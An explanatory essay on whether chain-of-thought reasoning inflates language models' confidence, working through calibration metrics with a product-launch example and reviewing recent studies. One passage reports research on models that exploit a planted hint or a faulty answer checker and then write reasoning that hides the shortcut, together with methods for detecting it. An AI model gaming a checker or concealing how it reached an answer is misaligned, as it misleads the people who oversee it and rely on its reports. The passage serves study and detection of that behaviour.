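# Chain-of-thought overconfidence in uncertain predictions, and scenario-based reasoning as a remedy

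## What do confidence, calibration and chain of thought mean?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, for example by answering a question. People now use these models to forecast events, often with probabilities. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Some researchers suspect that this makes uncertain outcomes look more certain than they are, at least when the reasoning follows a single line of events. One proposed remedy is scenario-based reasoning, in which the model describes several ways events could go before making a judgment. The terms needed to test either idea are easy to confuse, because "confidence" and "probability" each refer to more than one quantity.

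Suppose we ask a model in early April whether a firm will launch its new product by 30 June, an example we will use throughout. The model might reason: "The firm has announced a June launch. Its factory began production in March, which leaves time to stock the shops. The regulator approved the firm's last three products without delay, so approval should come in May. The firm has booked advertising for the middle of June. A launch by 30 June is therefore 95% likely."

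Each step is reasonable, but an approval that "should come" in May is treated as certain by the end, and the text doesn't cover the case where it comes late or not at all. That alone doesn't make 95% wrong. Whether the number is too high depends on how often launches with similar evidence happen on time, and the argument contains no information about that.

### How a model writes an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw, in which a setting called temperature controls the weighting. At a low temperature the software picks the most likely tokens more often, and at zero it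 always picks the most likely one, at least in theory.

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The model generates it the same way as any other text. It matters because later tokens depend on it. For example, the sentence about the regulator changes the probabilities of everything after it, including the "95" at the end.

### Two senses of "deterministic"

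Here, a "deterministic chain of thought" means reasoning that follows one course of events and treats each step as settled, as the April answer does with the approval.

Engineers use the same word for something else, namely decoding at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the rule, which in plain notation is:

next token = the token w with the highest p(w | question, text so far)

The decoding temperature does not determine whether a model's reasoning considers one future or several. A model at temperature zero could produce the same careful comparison of a June launch, a delayed approval and a factory fault on every run, while ten answers sampled at temperature one could be worded differently but all assume approval in May. Changing the temperature therefore does not test for single-path reasoning.

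Temperature zero does not guarantee identical text, because computers round numbers and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests a server handles together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when one small reasoning model ran in low-precision arithmetic, these differences made its accuracy on a mathematics competition vary with a standard deviation of up to 9%. Higher precision removed nearly all of this variation.

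### Stated confidence, token probability and the chance of the event

The "95% likely" in the launch answer is verbalised confidence, the degree of certainty that a model states in words or numbers. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the next piece of text. If the token "95" has a probability of 0.6 when the answer reaches its final number, about four in ten runs continued from that point at a temperature of one would end in a different number. The 0.6 measures how likely the model is to write "95" at that point. It doesn't measure the chance of a launch or confirm that 95% is right. The probability of the event is the chance that the product is on sale by 30 June, given what one could know in April.

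Researchers often use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the makers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities, while asking for confidence as a number works with any model. It also warns that the stated number may partly reflect the wording of the request.

Random choices show how far token probabilities can be from true probabilities, because the true probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", told the models to reply only with the result, and recorded the token probabilities. They ran each prompt five times unchanged and five times with an added cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Both models answered "heads" every time. The token probability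 of that answer was 1.0 to the precision given, and still 0.998 or higher when the prompt asked for a fair coin. For the die, both models always answered "4". Adding the word "fair" raised DeepSeek-Chat's average token probability for that answer from 0.3 to 0.59, further from the true value of one in six.

In follow-up conversations, both models could state the correct distributions. For a fair coin, the verbalised probability of heads was the correct 50%, while the token probability of "heads" was close to 100%. Anyone who read the token probability as a forecast would have concluded that the coin almost always lands heads.

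Later models show a similar pattern in how often they give each answer, though these are counts of answers and not token probabilities. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models toss a coin 50 times each at a temperature of one, with reasoning switched off. In English, GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same side in all 50 trials. The language mattered a good deal, and GPT 5.1 split 54 to 46 in Chinese. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers for each of 448 random processes and tested statistically whether the answers could have come from the right distribution. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15% of the problems and no model passed on more than 40%. Reasoning helped somewhat.

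All of these tests measure how well a model imitates chance. A model could be bad at that and still be good at stating a probability, which is what forecasting the launch requires. But the tests do show that a model's certainty about a word can't be read as the probability of an outcome.

### Calibration, worked through ten forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should happen. A forecaster is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model that its developers had trained to forecast news events. When its stated confidence was 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time.

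For a yes-or-no question, confidence here means the higher of the probabilities assigned to "yes" and "no". A forecast that gives the launch a 5% chance is 95% confident in "no launch", and can be just as overconfident as a forecast that gives it a 95% chance.

The next example uses ten invented forecasts. Eight are about yes-or-no questions, like the one about the launch. The other two are about which of several months a launch will happen in, so even the most likely month can have a probability of only 40%.

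| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +20 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +20 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| 74% on average | 10 | 6 | 60% | +14 points |

Write p for the stated confidence in an answer, and y for the outcome: 1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong. With N forecasts, the overall gap is the average of p − y:

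gap = (1/N) × Σ (p − y) = 0.74 − 0.60 = +0.14

A positive gap means overconfidence on the whole. The weakness of this measure is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids the cancelling. It sorts the forecasts into groups with similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each group without its sign, and averages these sizes in proportion to the number n of forecasts in each group:

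ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence in the group − share right in the group|

For the ten forecasts, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. Because models output many different numbers, researchers usually sort them into ten bands of equal width, and the ECE depends on the choice of bands. With a single band for all ten forecasts, it would fall to 0.14.

That 0.14 equals the overall gap, and ECE can never be smaller than the size of the overall gap. The overall gap is the weighted sum of the group gaps, and ECE is the same sum with the signs removed, which can't reduce the size of the total. In the example, the signed sum is 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.14 and the unsigned sum is 0.18. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove a more general form of this in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. ECE equals the size of the overall gap when every group errs in the same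 direction, which is why *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) treats equality as a sign of pure overconfidence or pure underconfidence.

ECE can't be lower than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and published results can be checked against this floor. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested a small Llama model on trick questions, with prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. For the longest reasoning, it reports an average confidence of about 0.98, an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.015, but those averages require an ECE of at least about 0.245. For answers without reasoning, it reports an ECE of 0.044 and a gap of 0.49, which is also impossible under the paper's definitions. Averaging over repeated runs can't explain either result, because the floor holds in every run. At least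 one number in each case is wrong, so the paper's ECE figures can't support a conclusion about how reasoning changes calibration.

### The Brier score and discrimination

The Brier score does without groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 70%, a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one 0.49. At 40%, a right answer adds 0.36 and a wrong one 0.16. The sum for the ten forecasts is 2.59, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.259. The single miss at 95% accounts for more than a third of the sum.

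The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Suppose the launch really has a chance q of happening and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the expected score is best when the forecast equals the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 95% has a worse one of about 0.27.

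Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on four-option questions, five scored worse. In the invented example, a forecaster who gave the same answers but said "60%" every time would have scored 0.24, slightly better than the 0.259 above, and would have had an ECE of zero.

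But the constant 60% doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten forecasts to rely on. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The ten forecasts contain 6 right and 4 wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 4)/24, or about 0.63. The constant 60% ties in every pair and gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, while a forecaster whose right answers all had higher confidence than the wrong ones would get 1.

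AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can have a high AUROC and still state numbers that are much too high. Sarfati and colleagues measured the same model's confidence in two ways, from the number it stated and from a small classifier they had trained on its internal activity. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.093 for the stated number and 0.044 for the classifier. A study that reports only AUROC or only ECE can therefore miss an improvement or a failure in the other.

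### What a single outcome can show

Suppose a forecaster gives the product a 70% chance of launching by 30 June, and it doesn't launch by then. The miss does not refute the forecast, because a 70% forecast allows for failure in three cases out of ten. A miss after a 95% forecast is stronger evidence against the forecast, but even those misses should happen one time in twenty.

A small group of forecasts is also weak evidence of calibration. In the table, one of the four forecasts at 95% failed. If the questions are unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least one failure in four such forecasts about 19% of the time. A 25% failure rate over a hundred unrelated questions would be very hard to explain by chance.

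The source of the uncertainty also matters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. ffrench-Constant and colleagues deliberately included questions of this kind, one of them about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which anyone who had walked past it that day could have answered. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the event itself. Before a fair coin is tossed, for practical purposes no amount of looking things up will tell you how it will land.

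The launch involves both kinds of doubt. The firm's managers may already know in April that the packaging is two months late, and a forecaster who found that out would be right to change the forecast. No one knows yet whether a supplier's warehouse will flood in June. More research, and perhaps more reasoning, can reduce the first kind of doubt but not the second. A forecast of 95% leaves one chance in twenty for the two together.

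## How could one line of reasoning make an uncertain outcome look certain?

The April answer gave the launch a 95% chance after assuming that approval would come in May. That number may be about right if approval does come then. But anyone who asks in April wants the overall chance of a launch, allowing for late approval, and can't get it by considering only one sequence of events.

### One trace out of many

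Imagine running the model on the launch question many times. In 60% of the runs, it writes a trace like the April one and ends with 95%. In the other 40%, it writes a trace in which the regulator asks for more tests, and ends with 20%. A forecast that takes both into account weights each number by how often its trace occurs:

P(yes) = Σ P(trace) × P(yes | trace) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

Here P(yes | trace) is the probability of a launch that the model gives after writing that trace. A user who runs the model once sees either 95% or 20%, and nothing in the text shows that other runs would have given a different probability. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses the same sum for language models' answers in general. The total support for an answer is the sum of its probabilities after each possible trace, each weighted by how likely the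 model is to write that trace.

Suppose the true chance of a launch is 65% whichever trace the model writes. The stated probabilities then average 65%, but each run is overconfident. Runs that state 95% are right 65% of the time, and runs that state 20%, which means 80% confidence in "no launch", are right 35% of the time. Average confidence is 89%, but 53% of the answers are right. The expected Brier score is about 0.36, compared with 0.23 for a forecaster who always says 65%.

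This depends on the trace carrying no information about the launch. For a single question, a random draw unconnected to the regulator decides which trace the model writes. But a trace can also bring in relevant facts. One trace might include the fact that the law gives the regulator 60 days to decide, which would make approval in May nearly certain. Then 95% would be a better forecast than its average with the 20% from a run that left out the rule.

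The weights can also be wrong. If the model wrote the optimistic trace in 90% of runs, the average would rise to about 88%, even though nothing about the regulator had changed. Averaging corrects for the chance involved in drawing a single trace, but it gives a good forecast only if the share of runs that produce each trace roughly matches the probability of the future it describes. Methods that sample many traces and combine them have the same limit.

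Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse:

before reasoning: P(answer is right | question)

after reasoning: P(answer is right | question, trace, answer)

The probability before reasoning is the chance that the model will solve the problem, while the probability after reasoning is the chance that the answer it reached is right. On a maths problem, the second can justifiably be much higher because the steps of the worked solution in the trace are evidence about the answer. The launch trace is weaker evidence. Recalled facts and correct calculations in it can help, but writing that approval should come in May doesn't make approval any more likely.

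### Steps that the text treats as settled

Say that a launch by 30 June needs five things to go well: the factory keeps to its schedule, the regulator approves in May, the packaging arrives, the shippers deliver and the final checks find no fault. Give each a 90% chance and assume that they are independent. The chance that all five go well is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

It is reasonable to say of each step on its own that it "should be fine", but a reasoning trace that treats all five as certain leaves out a 41% chance that at least one fails. For the launch to have a 95% chance of happening, each of the five independent steps would need about a 99% chance of success.

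The steps may not be independent. A strike could delay several of them together, so all five would go well more often than 59% of the time. If the steps only ever failed together, the figure would be 90%, and it can't be higher because all five can't go well more often than any one of them does. The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary. If the firm could use its old packaging, a late delivery wouldn't stop the launch, and multiplying all five chances would make the forecast too low.

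Averaging over runs doesn't remove this error. If every trace takes the shipping for granted, so does the average.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

Experiments are needed to show whether a single trace misleads in practice, as the arithmetic shows it could. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared answers with and without a chain of thought from four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the questions covered pet breeds, general knowledge, visual maths and university-level problems. The study also tested a version of one model that its developers had trained to reason.

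They attribute this to what they call implicit answer conditioning. A reasoning trace usually reaches a conclusion before the model writes its official answer. Once the trace contains "so the gap is 3 inches", the model is very likely to write the token "3" as its answer, whether or not that is correct. The token's probability then measures how well the answer fits the trace.

To track how confidence changed during reasoning, Welch and colleagues cut the traces of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at successive points on the visual maths questions. At each cut, they measured how much the probability of the model's final answer had changed from its value without any reasoning. Some rise was almost guaranteed, because they tracked whichever answer the trace ended up supporting. But the rise was nearly identical for right and wrong answers. If the reasoning had added good evidence, the probability should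 have risen more when the answer was right.

They also had the model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, on 200 of the maths questions, with all its earlier answers in view. The probability of the first answer was clearly below 1, but after a single round, the probability of later answers was close to 1. Welch and colleagues write that accuracy did not improve, though they give no accuracy figures for the later rounds. The test is artificial, but it shows that the probability can rise without new evidence, because the model had received only its own earlier answer.

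A masking test gives more direct evidence of the cause. On about 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the trace mentioned the final answer, the researchers blanked out every mention and measured the answer's probability again. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On visual maths, however, blanking out the answer raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.20, far below the 0.52 without reasoning. Either the trace on those questions implies the answer without stating it, or something else also lowers the score.

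Trace length does not explain the inflation, since longer traces were associated with lower confidence. The effect depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. The table compares three measures. The ranking scores are for Qwen3-VL-8B and use the same scale as before, and the last column covers four models on four datasets.

| Measure of confidence | Ranking score, visual maths: without → with reasoning | Ranking score, pet breeds: without → with reasoning | Settings where reasoning worsened ECE |
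|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.71 → 0.23 | 13 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 6 of 16 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.26 | 0 of 16 |

Token probabilities rose with reasoning for both right and wrong answers, while the other two measures showed no systematic rise. Agreement among samples did well on calibration, but its ranking of pet breeds got worse, so it isn't always reliable.

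None of the three measures is a probability written by the model. Even the self-report is measured as the probability of the token "yes". So the study is good evidence that reasoning inflates token probabilities in these models, but it doesn't show that a forecaster who writes "95%" after reasoning would have written a lower number before reasoning.

### Does the first guess lock in?

Hiremath and Hiremath, whose impossible ECE figures came up earlier, do make a claim about stated numbers. Their "Hypothesis Lock-In Model" has three stages:

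1. The language model draws a first hypothesis from the question, for example "the launch will be on time".
2. It writes its reasoning token by token, and each token depends on that hypothesis and on the text so far.
3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on the whole text.

From this they derive the proposition that more reasoning raises confidence even when the chance of being right stays the same. The proof defines consistency as the share of tokens in the trace that support the first hypothesis. It assumes that each new token is at least as likely to support that hypothesis as the one before, that stated confidence never falls as consistency rises, and that the answer is right exactly when the first hypothesis was. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, because they fix the answer and tie confidence to a quantity that can only grow on average. The proposition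 therefore states clearly what lock-in would mean, but it gives no independent reason to think language models work this way.

The appendix weakens the argument. It first treats the expected share of supporting tokens as constant for a given hypothesis, in which case neither consistency nor confidence would grow with length. The growth comes entirely from the added assumption that later tokens support the hypothesis more often.

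The experiment used 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. Four prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or a full treatment that tries several approaches and checks the work. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, received all four. Hiremath and Hiremath ran the larger Llama-3.3-70B only with the no-reasoning prompt, so its results don't show the effect of a longer trace.

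Their summary table gives accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE. Adding the gap to the accuracy gives the average stated confidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Gap | Implied confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

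The ECE figures for light and medium reasoning are impossible in the same way as the other two. Even if all four were correct, they wouldn't match the theory. Hiremath and Hiremath define calibration drift as an ECE that falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, but the ECE they report rises and then falls.

If the accuracy and gap columns are right, overconfidence fell overall as reasoning increased, contrary to the paper's title, which says that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". Confidence was already about 95% without any reasoning and rose by three points with the heaviest reasoning. Accuracy rose by 28 points, so the gap between them halved. Overconfidence grew only from light to medium reasoning, where accuracy fell by eight points and confidence rose slightly.

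The data are weak evidence in either direction. The researchers kept only 42% of the responses, dropping those that lacked a readable answer or a numerical confidence. As they point out, a model that is unsure may be more likely to hedge in words, so the filter could have removed the least confident responses. The heaviest prompt also asked the model to try several approaches, which changes the kind of reasoning as well as its length.

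### Committing to an answer early

Two other studies from 2026 looked for commitment directly, by stopping models partway through their reasoning.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each reasoning trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each cut they made the model answer several times and recorded the share of answers that matched its answer after the full trace. They call this share confidence, but it measures agreement between answers and isn't a probability that the model states. They classed a trace as progressive if the share rose steadily along it, and as prematurely confident otherwise.

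They ran two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions and had another model, o3-mini, look for logical flaws in the traces. Prematurely confident traces had more flaws on all four sets, but the difference was large only on common-sense questions:

| Questions | Flaws per premature trace | Flaws per progressive trace |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
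| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories and puzzles | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Even among correctly answered common-sense questions, 12.5% of premature traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of progressive ones, though the cut-off between the groups was slightly different here. A second monitoring model agreed with o3-mini on whether a trace had any flaw for 84% of the common-sense questions.

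One of the paper's examples raises doubts about what the monitor counted. The question is which idea a man named James might not like. According to the trace, he would probably favour "control model", and the final answer is "manual". Gai and colleagues present this as an answer that contradicts its reasoning, but the two look consistent, because an idea James would favour is a bad answer to a question about what he dislikes.

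They then tried to train the habit away. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, they stopped each trace at six points and measured how often the model's answer was correct at each one. They multiplied these six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, added the results, and subtracted a multiple of the total from the training signal. If the share of correct answers rises evenly from 0% to 100%, the total is −0.7 and the trace gets a bonus. If the share stays at 0% or 100% throughout, the total is zero and the trace gets no bonus.

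On a hard version of an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy was 61.1% after this training, compared with 19.1% after ordinary training, and 45.5% of traces had flaws, compared with 93.5%. Part of the accuracy gain came from letting incorrect traces earn a bonus if the model was right at some point. When the researchers applied the new signal only to traces with correct final answers, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. Gains were smaller on science questions, where the largest model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.5%, and on the easy version of the puzzle, where accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4%.

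These gains are in accuracy and quality of reasoning. Gai and colleagues did not test whether the models' stated probabilities became better calibrated, and the method might not suit forecasts. A puzzle has an answer that good reasoning can reach, so confidence should grow as the model works. If the launch depends mostly on things nobody can know in April, a good forecast may start at 65% and stay there. Training that rewards steadily rising confidence in the outcome could teach the model to sound surer than it should.

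Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied models that reach an answer by a shortcut and then write reasoning that hides the shortcut. They created shortcuts in maths and code problems by telling the model that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct, by training it on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, or by training it with a faulty checker that, in maths, also accepted any multiple of five. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed only with the help of the hint or the fault.

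After each reasoning step, the researchers forced the model to begin its answer and measured how concentrated the probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. Concentration tended to be high early in shortcut traces and to build up gradually in faithful ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, this signal separated shortcuts from faithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.93 in maths and 0.64 to 0.77 in code.

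Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each step. These ratings were poor at separating shortcut traces from faithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 or less in five of the six settings. In three of those, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the model tended to state lower confidence on shortcut traces than on faithful ones. This fits poorly with the lock-in theory, in which early commitment should raise stated confidence.

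Early commitment also isn't always a mistake. In the two settings with hints, every shortcut answer was right, because the hint gave the true answer and the definition of a shortcut required the model to succeed with it. High confidence from the start was therefore justified, even though the reasoning was misleading about where the answer came from. Only the faulty checker produced shortcuts that were wrong. Both studies mainly measure when a model commits to an answer, not whether its confidence is too high.

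### Revision, and how to recognise lock-in

An obvious objection to the lock-in theory is that models can change their answers partway through a trace. Hiremath and Hiremath accept this, and their results suggest that it happened. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74% with longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning probably changed some answers, unless the filtering of responses produced the rise.

Other studies suggest that models do revise their answers, but not often. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer multiple-choice questions at successive points in their reasoning. The models never changed their answer on about half of the questions, and changed it only a few times on most of the rest. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what models write after their first candidate answer. Most of that text confirmed the answer, and in most cases, fewer than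 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a small trained classifier to read a model's confidence from its internal activity. In 215 of 522 traces on exam questions, the classifier's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared twice as often in the remaining traces, which suggests that they usually reflect real doubt.

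A stable answer is weak evidence of lock-in, though. Models can often answer an exam question correctly at once, which leaves nothing to revise. In a forecast, the probability can also change a great deal without changing the answer. For example, a model could favour "yes" throughout the launch trace while its probability rises from 65% to 95%, and counting changed answers would not show this.

Comparing forecasts before and after reasoning would be more informative. Researchers have used forced answering on forecasting models, which provides the earlier forecast by making the model answer with its reasoning left empty. If forecasts of 65% are calibrated, the forecasts that replace them after reasoning should still average 65%. For example, reasoning about 100 launches forecast at 65% might move 60 of them to 95% and 40 to 20%. If it moves all 100 to 95%, either the earlier forecasts were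 too low or the later ones are too high. If about 95 of the launches then happen on time, the higher confidence was justified. If only about 65 do, the reasoning made the model overconfident.

That comparison would reveal overconfidence, but the cause might not be lock-in, because the model could also have overlooked a step or relied on a false claim. To test for lock-in, experimenters could change the opening of the trace while keeping the evidence the same. Some traces would begin with "approval should come in May" and others with "approvals often run late". Forecasts that stay far apart would suggest lock-in, since a model that weighs the evidence should reach similar forecasts from either opening.

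Experimenters could also add news halfway through the reasoning, such as a two-month backlog at the regulator. A model that bases its confidence on the evidence should then become much less confident, while one that had already committed to an outcome would still end close to 95%.

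## Does reasoning raise confidence too far on questions that already have answers?

Researchers can test whether reasoning makes a model overconfident by asking it thousands of questions with known answers. They can compare its confidence with its results the same day, instead of waiting until the end of June as in the launch example. These questions involve only one of the two kinds of doubt in that example, doubt from missing knowledge.

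Most experiments on these questions asked models to state their confidence. Long reasoning made the stated confidence more reliable in some experiments and raised confidence in wrong answers in others. These results conflict partly because the experiments compared different things.

### Long reasoning against little or none

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared each of six models trained to write long reasoning traces with an ordinary model from the same family. All the models had about 32 billion parameters. The ordinary models were prompted to reason too, but in short chains. Every model then chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The six sets of 1,000 questions covered general knowledge and harder multiple-choice problems.

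The long-reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC together in 33 of 36 comparisons. These are the results for three pairs on one set of general-knowledge questions, with the ordinary model's figure before the arrow:

| Models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
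| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

In all three pairs, the long-reasoning model was better calibrated even though it got fewer answers right, so the improvement wasn't due to better answers. Compared with the other model in the pair, its stated confidence must have been lower by a wider margin than its accuracy was. All the models remained overconfident, and even R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence was rarely below 55%.

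The paper's tables give identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six sets of questions, so at least one model's figures are probably a copying error. Without these two models, the remaining long-reasoning models win 21 of 24 comparisons, so the overall result holds. But Qwen3 would have been the cleanest test, because the same model can run with long reasoning switched on or off, while the models in the other pairs also differ in their training.

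Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, avoided that problem by comparing one model with itself. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen 270 questions on facts and mathematics and controlled the length of its reasoning. They cut the trace off when it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" to make the model continue if it stopped early.

Without reasoning, stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Better answers explain at most part of the AUROC gain, because on the factual questions about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy only went from 51% to 53%.

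This is an improvement in discrimination, but the model's stated confidence was still much too high. After reasoning, its confidence averaged about 95% when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong. Its overall average was about 89%, which is 26 points above its accuracy of 63%.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty that it can report without first writing out the possibilities. To test this, they gave the reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to predict the answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty identified wrong answers about as well as the first model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85 for traces of about 3,400 tokens.

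That shows that the trace contains enough information to produce a useful confidence number, but another of their results suggests that the model already had such information before it reasoned. They sampled ten short answers to each question without any reasoning and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This measure, called semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.88. The model's answers therefore showed signs of a likely error before it reasoned, but its stated confidence didn't reflect them.

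### Larger reasoning budgets

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having reasoning models reason for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini answered questions from five standard tests at low, medium and high levels of reasoning, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

According to the abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but the paper's results are more mixed. Averaged over the five tests, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut ECE by 5.5%. Neither changed much on StrategyQA, where questions need several unstated steps. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, whose makers selected short factual questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Accuracy there rose slightly, but ECE rose by much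 more.

ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises, because a model that states high confidence almost every time becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right. Mei and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested for overall calibration, with correlations between accuracy and ECE from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, though each correlation is based on only five tests. The accuracy and confidence figures from Hiremath and Hiremath also fit this pattern, since overconfidence in their small Llama model shrank mainly because accuracy rose.

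The best evidence of harm comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high reasoning, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so both models became somewhat more confident in wrong answers.

That is bad for anyone who relies on those answers, but confidence may also have risen on questions that the models always got right, where a rise would be welcome. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors rather than AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether deeper reasoning made confidence better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

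Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels many of its findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the model to guess each statement's hidden label. They did the same with 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

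They varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from zero to 24,576 tokens. They measured overconfidence by converting the labels to numbers and comparing the model's average guess with the experts' average. On the climate statements, the guesses were 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a short budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

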